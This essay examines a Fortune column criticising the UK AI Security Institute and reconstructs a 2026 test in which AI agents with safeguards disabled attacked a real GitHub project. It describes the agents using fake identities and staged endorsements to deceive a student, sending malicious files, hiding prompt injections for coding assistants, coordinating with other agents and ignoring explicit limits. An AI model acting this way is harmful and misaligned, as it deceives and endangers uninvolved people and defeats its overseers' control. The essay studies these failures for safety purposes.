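# Fortune's case for closer scrutiny of the UK AI Security Institute after the July 2026 GitHub incident

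## The column and the institute it criticises

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a routine test of hacking ability when some AI agents in the test began to act against real people and organisations on the open internet. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August in its *Incident Report* (2026). It wrote in the accompanying technical paper, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

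Three weeks later, Jeremy Kahn used the incident to begin a broader attack on AISI, arguing that it needs far more outside scrutiny than it gets. Kahn is the AI editor of the American business magazine Fortune. His article, *A troubling recent rogue AI incident* (2026), appeared on 25 August in Eye on AI, the Fortune newsletter he co-writes.

Two pieces of news from the week before prompted the column. UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) that AISI had a new director, Henry de Zoete. Reuters (2026) interviewed Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Demir had warned against a malicious pull request (a proposed change to a software project's code, which the project's maintainer accepts or rejects). Two other users told him he was wrong. AISI later told him that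 he had been arguing with one of its agents, which ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

### The argument in outline

Before criticising AISI, Kahn explains why it matters outside Britain. Many of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, have agreed to let AISI test them before release. They often include its findings in their system cards, the technical reports published with new models. AISI is also one of the few organisations with several cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which testers measure an agent's hacking ability. Kahn credits it as the first government body of its kind and a model for others. He acknowledges that it caught the July behaviour itself, told Demir and went public, and he expects de Zoete to do the job well.

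The first four charges below concern how AISI runs its tests, and the last three concern its relationship with the companies whose models it tests.

1. AISI did not watch its agents closely enough. It took three days to catch them, and Kahn finds it unclear why its evaluators were not monitoring in real time, so that they could step in.
2. AISI took weak precautions with models that had their safeguards removed. Kahn questions whether it did enough to keep such a model inside its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment that keeps an agent away from its operator's other systems), and whether it had properly weighed the risk of testing ever more powerful models in that state.
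3. AISI did not pause. Earlier in July OpenAI's models had escaped that company's test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face; Kahn emailed AISI to ask what it was doing to prevent the same thing, and on 22 July a spokesperson replied that it was "studying the behavior seen in this incident".
4. Nobody has to answer for what happened. Kahn cites the AI researcher and entrepreneur Ed Newton-Rex, who pointed out that the agent's actions probably broke the UK's Computer Misuse Act, and doubts that anyone will hold AISI or its staff accountable.
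5. AISI is silent on whether mitigations, the measures that companies take to reduce the risks its tests have found, are good enough. Companies usually do not spell these measures out, and Kahn asks whether AISI's experts even know what they are.
6. AISI depends on the companies' goodwill. No law obliges them to share their models, and Kahn suspects that AISI avoids criticising them for fear of losing access.
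7. The result, at worst, is safety washing: a company uses the appearance of safety work to seem safer than it is. On this view AISI's findings in a system card give the public false assurance about the model.

Kahn argues that Parliament should hold an inquiry into what AISI is doing and whether it takes enough precautions. He says de Zoete could also push for wider powers, but should first make sure that AISI's tests are not causing more harm than they prevent.

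The two groups of charges are independent of each other. AISI would still have had no duty to say whether a model is safe to release if the July test had gone perfectly, and a regulator with a legal right to access every model could still leave its agents unwatched for three days. So an inquiry into the July test would do little about the last three charges, and wider powers would do little about the first four.

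Kahn is also surer of some charges than of others. He describes the first two as "not clear", so more facts about the test could settle them either way. He supports the third with a dated email. The column offers the least evidence for the sixth, that AISI is afraid. Kahn writes that "one gets the sense" of this, and he cites no official, employee or company in support. The charge could still be true, and people inside such an arrangement have reasons to keep quiet about it.

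### What AISI is and what it tests

AISI goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, according to *Nate Burnikell*, the UK government's official biography of a taskforce member who is now AISI's chief strategy officer. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, presented it in DSIT's *Introducing the AI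 Safety Institute*. Kahn quotes the founding documents' statement that it "is not a regulator".

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, who by then ran DSIT, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

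AISI has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its June 2026 advertisement for the director's post. A month earlier, the New York Times reported roughly 100 employees, probably counting only the technical staff. AISI says on its website that it receives £66 million per financial year and has priority access to national supercomputing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times reported total government backing of £360 million, compared with the roughly $10 million that the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive in 2026. At the exchange rate the newspaper used, AISI's yearly £66 million is almost nine times the American figure. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October.

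Given those numbers, a lack of money is not an obvious excuse for the lapses Kahn alleges, though a lack of staff might be a better one. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for this field. The New York Times found that many of them had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

AISI has a red team, a group that acts as an attacker and tries to get past the safeguards on AI models. In May 2026, a New York Times reporter watched the team try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, so the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it complied. The team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the flaw and reports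 back. According to The New York Times, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

Tests of a model's capabilities are run differently, with some of its safeguards off, because the testers want to know how much the model could do for someone who had already got past them. For hacking, these safeguards include cyber classifiers, which are filters that a developer adds to a model to block hacking-related misuse. Kahn relays the companies' explanation that supplying models this way saves time, because AISI would otherwise have to find a reliable way round the safeguards first.

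The July test was of this second sort. The AI Security Institute described its conditions as "deliberately permissive", with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. In his second charge, Kahn writes of Mythos "escaping" a controlled environment, but an agent given internet access by design can reach GitHub without breaking out of anything. The better question is why AISI gave the agents that access and how it limited their use of it.

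AISI has become best known for its work on hacking. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would usually need 20 hours. In April, Anthropic announced the first Mythos model but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

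AISI also tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, whether they can copy themselves or carry out AI research unaided, and how well they persuade. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, as its then director Adam Beaumont wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025). It had also published a study in *Science* of AI persuasion, with over 76,000 participants. It also researches alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits it was given. Some of this research examines whether models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. AISI gives away much of its software, including Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. Its Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams.

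Other governments have copied AISI mainly because most of them lack people who understand frontier models well enough to check what the companies tell them, and AISI put such people inside the state. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told The New York Times. The newspaper lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Australia, for example, opened its centre in 2026, after Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, went there in 2025 to meet government leaders. Kahn counts at least ten such bodies, "from Kenya to Canada", besides the American one, which he misnames the "U.S. AI Security Institute". AISI also helped launch an international network through which these institutes work on measurement methods.

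The column deserves an answer in large part because other governments used AISI's design as a template. If that design has the structural faults Kahn describes, those governments may have reproduced them, with smaller budgets and fewer specialists.

### A new director and a new department

De Zoete arrived after a long period under an interim director. AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, had moved to a more senior post in DSIT in 2025, and Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026.

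As Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, the new director led the work of setting up both AISI and the Bletchley Park summit, according to his official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He advised DSIT on investment and AI from March to August 2026. Between the two roles he held a visiting fellowship at Oxford, which he still has. He also co-founded Look After My Bills, a service that switched households to cheaper energy deals, sold it in 2019, and has since invested in more than a hundred start-ups. Earlier in his career, he advised the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove and was digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026).

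Kahn gives de Zoete the task of making AISI's tests safe, which is only partly fair. AISI's June advertisement described the director and the chief research officer as "equal co-leaders". The chief research officer leads on science and technical capability, while the director leads on policy, national security and operations, and has to ensure "robust governance, security, ethics, assurance and risk-management arrangements". So the director's job description already included managing risk a month before the incident, but the chief research officer is responsible for the scientific direction of the tests. The leadership changed again at the end of September, when Leung stepped back from her full-time post for personal reasons and became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

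AISI's place in government changed that summer. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and announced a reorganisation of Whitehall on his first day, as Global Government Forum reported in *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’*. The reorganisation abolished DSIT, which had existed only since 2023. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, objected that DSIT "made sense" as a department because it brought related policy areas together.

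Kahn reports that Burnham disbanded DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. In *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, the UK government said that it would redistribute DSIT's functions and that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. A second official page, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, has AISI going to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. AISI's own website was out of date. Its home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT in October, and the site's footer still placed it there at the end of November.

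The government published the fact sheet on the day AISI's spokesperson answered Kahn's email about Hugging Face, three days before the agents began to misbehave. It is not known whether the upheaval distracted anyone, and Kahn does not suggest that it did.

The minister responsible for AISI stayed the same. Kanishka Narayan became Minister for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July, jointly in the Cabinet Office and the renamed business department, and AISI is in the Cabinet Office half of his portfolio, according to the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. He had been responsible for AISI as a junior DSIT minister since September 2025, so by the time of the incident he had spent ten months in charge of the political oversight that Kahn finds inadequate. His rank did change, and he said in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in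 the age of AI* (2026), that Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table.

Kahn expected the move to give de Zoete more influence over AI policy than his predecessors had, and events that autumn supported his view. On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham had AISI publish the letter the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to the AI companies, and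 AISI is to publish details of new international safety standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

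## What the AI agents did between 25 and 28 July 2026

Kahn's first four charges all stem from one test, which began as a comparison of two cyber ranges. AISI ran seven models on its existing range and a new one. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test*, an analysis for the software-security company Socket, that both were versions of a range named "Doing Life". The second version was harder, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

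In each run, AISI gave an agent a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on the simulated network, and left it to work alone. The agent had a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with hacking tools, and it could write code and run commands without anyone's approval. The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. It said it wanted to match the conditions of a capable human attacker, who would also have internet access, and that the agents needed to download tools. It added that the public does not get the models in this form.

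The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. The agents could still reach systems outside AISI, and agents in different runs could interact by reading and writing on the same public website.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI later reviewed all 122 runs, a total of 212,840 messages, first with automated scanning and then with experts. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, its term for distinct acts by an agent outside the scope of its test, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

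| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The figure of 19 made the headlines, but it is the least useful number in the table. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers tied the actions to "a few connected behaviors" and did not regard them as 19 different cases. The count also depends on a judgement about where one action ends and the next begins. If an agent invents a person, writes to a developer in that person's name and then posts a comment under the same name, one reader could count one action and another could count three.

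The AI Security Institute (AISI) also wrote that the cases arose "primarily" from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained activity. That can't be quite right numerically. If each of the ten runs had at least one action of its own, the busiest Mythos 5 run can account for at most nine of the 19. Either AISI gave that run more weight because of how serious it was, or it is also counting later runs that picked up what the first agent left behind.

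The share of runs is a better measure, but it is still a poor guide to how often such things would happen elsewhere, partly because there were so few runs. If every run were an independent trial, nine in 43 would be consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%, and one in 35 with a rate of under 1% to about 15%. The 44 clean runs do not rule out similar problems in the other five models. Split evenly, they come to about nine per model, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still get through nine runs cleanly about one time in eight.

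The runs were not independent, though. OpenAI wrote in its account of the test that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent had reused a GitHub token, a credential much like a password, that another lab's agent had left in public view. Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's record in this test therefore depends on another company's model having taken part. If AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol alone, the agent might have found another way to misbehave, or it might not have.

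AISI said that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely they were in others. Its later work shows how much the conditions matter. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which began with a record of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Mythos 5's rate was again well above GPT-5.6 Sol's, but neither the 21% nor the 60% can be applied to ordinary use.

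### The attempt on myNetwork

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent searched the open internet for words connected with the range's fictional setting. Coincidental matches led it to two developers unconnected to AISI and to a real GitHub project, which Reuters identified as myNetwork, a network-scanning program. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would install the project's next update, and that malicious code in the update would let it into the simulated network.

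This was a plan for a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they trust and install. A human maintainer would have to accept the change first, so much of what the agent did next was an attempt to get that approval or bypass it.

The agent began by opening a pull request under an invented identity. The proposed change looked like a legitimate bug fix but contained hidden malware. The agent commented that it had done "a quick self-review" and thought the change was ready. It looked up the maintainers, collected their email addresses and went through their activity on GitHub. It also changed the attack over time, and Gooding counts three successive versions of the malicious code.

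A stranger then warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to make the code look harmless, and passed the malware off as an accidental leftover from private testing. Meanwhile, it kept asking the maintainer to accept the change.

The agent also used a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. "Brandt" claimed to be a myNetwork user who had independently reviewed the code and found nothing wrong with it. Willison describes a figure in AISI's technical report that summarises the model's reasoning at this point. The agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal, so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for "the independent verification".

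That passage is hard to read as a misunderstanding. AISI could not establish how far the agent took the people on the page to be real, but its plan was to mislead them either way.

The agent considered returning under yet another identity. The maintainer closed the pull request, writing that they had rejected the update "for security reasons".

Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that AISI said it had never before seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person without prompting. AISI considered this the biggest difference from the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the preceding weeks. In those incidents, Gooding explains, agents had reached real computers but had not tried to manipulate people.

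Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, was not surprised by the recent incidents in general. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Her description fits the pull request well, since AISI had asked for a break-in and disguised code is a common way to achieve one. It fits the invented German engineer less well, since AISI had not asked for a fake identity, although it had not ruled one out.

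### Sinan Can Demir's side of it

The stranger was Sinan Can Demir, a third-year student from Konya, Turkey, who had planned to spend the last week of July on his résumé. He attended university in Texas and had been rejected for more than 20 internships over the summer. Some people in the industry treat GitHub activity as a sign of an applicant's productivity, so he looked for projects that needed help.

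That is how he came across myNetwork and the pull request. He wrote on the project's page, "The PR contains a hidden malware dropper." A dropper is a program that installs other malicious software. He also found instructions for AI systems that the agent had hidden on another page. SC Media reports that he found these instructions while looking into the pull request, but in Gooding's account he noticed them first and tested the code afterwards.

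Two apparently unconnected users replied, explaining in detail why he was wrong. He told Reuters that their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He had gone to GitHub to build a public record that employers would look at, and a false accusation against another developer would have become part of it.

To check his first conclusion, he ran the code in his own sandbox and asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to help him assess it. Claude was a different Anthropic model from the one that had written the malware. Both checks supported his conclusion, and he stood by it.

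Demir thought the AI he was arguing with was a person "because it was clearly lying to me", he said, and he had not believed an AI could lie to real developers. He was shocked when AISI contacted him to explain. The experience made him more sympathetic to the view that AI companies should slow down and understand the technology better before improving it further.

Demir's story is well supported. Reuters checked the exchange against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, and SC Media matched him to "PERSON_C" in AISI's technical report. His doubts are the only part that rests solely on his word. Less is known about the maintainer's side, because Reuters could not reach the maintainer. Nobody has reported how close the maintainer came to accepting the code before Demir spoke up, or whether the second account's endorsement had any effect.

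AISI's public summary credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code and separately mentions a member of the public who opened it in an isolated environment. Demir's account and the archived messages suggest that he caught it and the maintainer then agreed with him. The maintainer's own review might have been enough, but the incident doesn't show that.

Five security and AI safety experts told Reuters they found the episode particularly disturbing because of the type of attack and the staged conversation around Demir. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, said it "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception".

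### Messages, planted instructions and notes for other agents

The pull request was the first of the four behaviours AISI considered most significant. The second was direct contact with real people. While the pull request was open, the agent wrote to both developers under invented names and sent five transfers through an online file-sharing service. Two contained malicious code. In the other three, the agent tried to persuade the maintainer to accept the change and release it.

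According to SC Media, the agent was trying to use the malicious files to infect the developers' computers and obtain their GitHub credentials, so that it could accept its own pull request without the maintainer's consent. AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened the files.

The third behaviour was aimed at other AI systems. Many programmers now work with coding assistants, agents that read a project's files and messages and act on them. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that such an assistant will read. The agent placed one, invisible to human readers, on the page of myPhotos, another project by the same developer, and addressed it by name to three coding assistants, including Anthropic's own Claude Code. The agent also posted a fake automated notice that the pull request had been approved, meant for the next AI agent that came along.

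Had the injection worked, the agent would not have needed to persuade anybody. The developer's own assistant would have run the malicious code.

The fourth behaviour, which AISI calls collaboration, linked runs that AISI had set up to be separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had left there. Later agents found and used these. Gooding describes a shared page that became a message board, and an account that agents in other runs took over after a Mythos 5 agent left its credential exposed.

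"Collaboration" may suggest more planning than there was. Some of it was closer to opportunism, since anyone who finds an exposed credential can use it. The messages are stronger evidence of collaboration, because the agent wrote them for other agents to act on. OpenAI's researchers reported something similar that August from the Hugging Face incident. According to Scientific American, their agents had used an internal software store as a message board for weeks and built another board when the company deleted the first.

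GitHub suspended one of the accounts, and Mythos 5 appealed against the suspension while posing as a human. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were attempts to find a path into the simulated network. Besides reusing the token, its agent tried to bypass GitHub's account-recovery process and request limits, and registered accounts with outside internet services. It then tried to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the public internet. No one has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's agent tried to deceive a particular person.

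### What harm AISI found

AISI assessed each event for its potential to cause real-world harm. It found no evidence that any harm had resulted, but acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. Its technical report describes two such effects, which Gooding summarises.

The first happened to Demir. When he ran the suspicious code in his sandbox, the agent could briefly run its own commands there. It did not get out or obtain any credentials. If he had run the code directly on his laptop, the result could have been much worse.

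The other effect came from a different run and involved GitHub, which was not part of the test. GitHub has an automated service that checks projects for outdated components. The service runs in containers, which are small, sealed-off environments on GitHub's own computers. Malicious code that a Mythos 5 agent had planted ran in at least 53 of them. AISI found no sign that the code had escaped the containers or compromised GitHub's underlying systems.

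GPT-5.6 Sol tried to expose its server, but OpenAI said that the set-up had not worked and that there was no evidence of any real system contacting it, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*.

AISI's conclusion seems sound but limited. Its reviewers could read everything the agents had written and done, but they could see less of what happened at the other end, so they could not settle the question of the opened files. AISI also appears to count only damage to systems, data or money as harm. Demir lost time and for a while doubted his own judgement, the maintainer had to deal with a fraud, and GitHub had to help clear up what the agents left behind. These burdens are small, but AISI's test imposed them on people who had not agreed to take part.

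The AI Security Institute called the margin "narrow" in several cases because the outcome had depended on alert people and not on any technical safeguard. It did not present the outcome as a success for its precautions. In the case of myNetwork, no filter stopped the pull request. A student who happened to be browsing for portfolio work noticed it and tested the code in isolation, and the maintainer believed him over two other accounts.

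A separate test by Anthropic gives some idea of what can happen when an AI agent doesn't have to persuade a maintainer. In that test, which the company disclosed the week before AISI's announcement, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Gooding reports that the package ran on 15 real systems and took credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it.

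If the attack in the AISI case had succeeded, malicious code in myNetwork's next version would probably have reached the maintainer and a handful of users. In the later experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 described the project it had attacked as a "tiny hobby repo" and cited download counts of two or three per release. For comparison, Reuters mentions two supply-chain attacks on a far larger scale, NotPetya and SolarWinds. NotPetya paralysed institutions across Ukraine in 2017, and the SolarWinds campaign let Russian spies into American government networks in 2020.

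However, the agent had chosen a small project because of a chance keyword match, not out of caution, and the same search could have led it to software that many thousands of people install. A project that large would probably have had more people checking its pull requests, though Gooding points out that many open-source projects are already overstretched and that an agent could try the same approach on many of them at once.

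## Why the agent acted against real people

Kahn calls the July episode a "rogue AI incident" but does not ask why the agent behaved as it did. The answer affects how much of the blame belongs to AISI. If a badly written task pushed an otherwise well-behaved model into attacking strangers, the fault would be mostly AISI's. If Mythos 5 was inclined to do such things anyway, Anthropic shares the responsibility, and anyone else who gives the model long tasks has reason to worry.

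### A hard task and a faulty prompt

In August, the AI Security Institute gave its first explanation, which was that the agent was trying to solve the challenge. The task was difficult, and the agent kept looking for a solution and found methods that involved deceiving people, which the institute had never told it to do.

AISI had told the agent to keep trying. Järviniemi and colleagues reprint the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. It described the model as an expert in a capture-the-flag competition, a contest to find hidden pieces of data, and advised, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". The agent's notes list several parts of the network as out of scope but mention no ban on approaching outsiders. AISI acknowledged that it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. It wrote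 that until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

Some of the prompts also mistakenly put the part of the network that the intended solution required off limits, so an agent that read them literally would conclude that it could not finish without breaking the rules. The myNetwork run had one of these prompts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's later analysis. The agent tried permitted methods first and failed. It then found a machine in the range that was contacting GitHub, which gave it the idea of planting malware in a GitHub project. Anthropic thought the mistake had made success within the rules "very difficult, if not impossible", so it judged the agent's overreach somewhat less severe.

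AISI agrees that nearly impossible tasks probably push models towards more "transgressive" solutions. But it doesn't accept that the faulty prompt fully explains the behaviour, because in some runs agents behaved the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

Another of AISI's findings further suggests that the prompt alone doesn't explain the agent's behavior. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), ten Mythos 5 runs had the faulty instructions, and the agent tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. (These are not the same ten runs as those with unsanctioned actions.) These attempts put no outsiders at risk, because AISI had intended the agents to use that route, but they show that the agents were willing to cross an explicit limit. Obedience to instructions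 that left no other route is therefore not an adequate explanation for why the agent turned to the internet.

### What AISI learned by editing the agent's notes

AISI and Anthropic each published a longer investigation on 23 October 2026. They had shared findings during their investigations, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, but the two organisations ran separate experiments.

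Järviniemi and colleagues first considered what seemed the most natural excuse for the agent, that it had mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise. A simulation belief is a model's stated view that the people and systems it is acting on are part of a test. The July transcripts contained reasoning both for and against this view. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the agent concluded in one passage that GitHub was "genuinely real", yet it still treated the developers as part of the scenario.

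A model can only hold a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks it periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. For the experiment, the researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change. The unedited version called the maintainers "personas", and the researchers replaced this and similar wording with neutral terms. They then added up to 16 clarifications. One changed a statement that the maintainer was an AI agent to say that the maintainer used an AI coding tool, and another noted that nobody had seen any machine in the range using the project's software.

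They either let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another AI model generating the internet's responses, or asked it direct questions about the maintainer instead. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 for each of the ten models.

Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it answered, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 clarifications in place it continued the attack in every trial. The researchers counted preparation as continuing, so not every trial ended with an attempt on the maintainer. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in three of 25 trials.

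Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably find those three trials concerning, but the other 22 are just as informative. Sixteen facts about the maintainer had no effect on the attack, while one explicit prohibition stopped it about seven times in eight. AISI might have prevented much of the July behaviour by forbidding the agents to act against anyone outside the range, but it could not have relied on this, given the seven runs in which agents ignored a limit they did have.

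Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when someone asked about it, but this does not establish that it considered the harm each time it attacked. The answers and the attacks came from separate branches of the experiment, and a direct question makes a model consider harm that it may never have considered while it was working. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over well to answering questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks.

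### The reasons Mythos 5 gave

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered no and gave reasons. The researchers sorted the bad reasons into 15 types. The most common, given in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 cited this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted as bait, but many human programmers keep such a file because they use the assistant.

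Other reasons were even weaker. One, in 34% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of the solution. This argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Another, in 12%, was that the date, 2026, was evidence of a made-up world. The date was correct, and Mythos 5 had been in use only since June of that year.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached the conclusion that let it continue its task and found justifications to match. They have three main arguments. First, all the invalid reasons they found favoured the maintainer being simulated. Second, Mythos 5 gave more of these reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. Third, when the researchers repeated their questions after every turn of the 25 continuations with all 16 clarifications,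 Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. However, another model, asked to assess the new information from the simulated internet, judged that it counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of those runs, was neutral in six, and supported a link in one.

Anthropic had reached a similar view in September, when it assessed four incidents in its own tests, including Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to PyPI. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It withdrew that claim, wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed, and instead diagnosed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

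In one check, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the PyPI incident on its own, without the history of the task. The fresh copies were much more likely than the working agent to see signs of a real system. The results were the same, so something about being in the middle of the task must have changed how the model read them.

In those incidents, the prompt had wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, which gave some support to the belief that it was in a simulation. AISI's system prompt contained no such statement and even invited the agent to install extra software packages, so Mythos 5's belief was less justified in AISI's test than in Anthropic's.

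### Anthropic's replays of the same run

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions but concentrates on the myNetwork run. Anthropic replayed that run's transcript many times from different points, without real internet access, to see what the model did next. Bot Mutiny reports percentages from these replays but not how many replays there were, so their precision is hard to judge.

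Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier thinking to mention a possible danger to real people. When replays started in the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of them, and in only 5% when Anthropic had edited the transcript to show that the model was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up.

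Timing probably explains why the 13% differs from AISI's result, in which 16 clarifications changed nothing. AISI made its edits when the agent had already chosen its target and made its plans, and was about to submit the malicious code. Anthropic's edits hardly worked at a comparable stage either. The two sets of results fit together if a thought about harm can keep Mythos 5 from starting an attack but rarely stops one it has started. The edits also differed in kind. AISI changed the facts in the agent's notes, while Anthropic put a concern about harm into the agent's own reasoning, which may have had a stronger effect at any stage.

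Anthropic also examined the other eight runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them, and that in five it expected an AI to review its code and tried to slip that reviewer instructions. These runs are evidence against treating the myNetwork attack as a fluke of one unlucky search.

Anthropic judged its own model's dishonesty more harshly than AISI had in August. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" and wrote that it had not seen this kind of social engineering against real people in any earlier incident or internal test. Overall, it rated the episode about as serious as the PyPI upload.

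Both investigations are weakened by their reliance on language models. A Claude model simulated the internet in AISI's experiments and in Anthropic's longer replays, and both organisations used language models to classify much of what happened. AISI's classifier was Opus 5, which was also one of the models under test. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't check all the classifications by hand. The broad findings would probably hold despite some misclassification, since 25 trials out of 25 leaves little room for doubt, but small differences between models might not.

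### How other models compared

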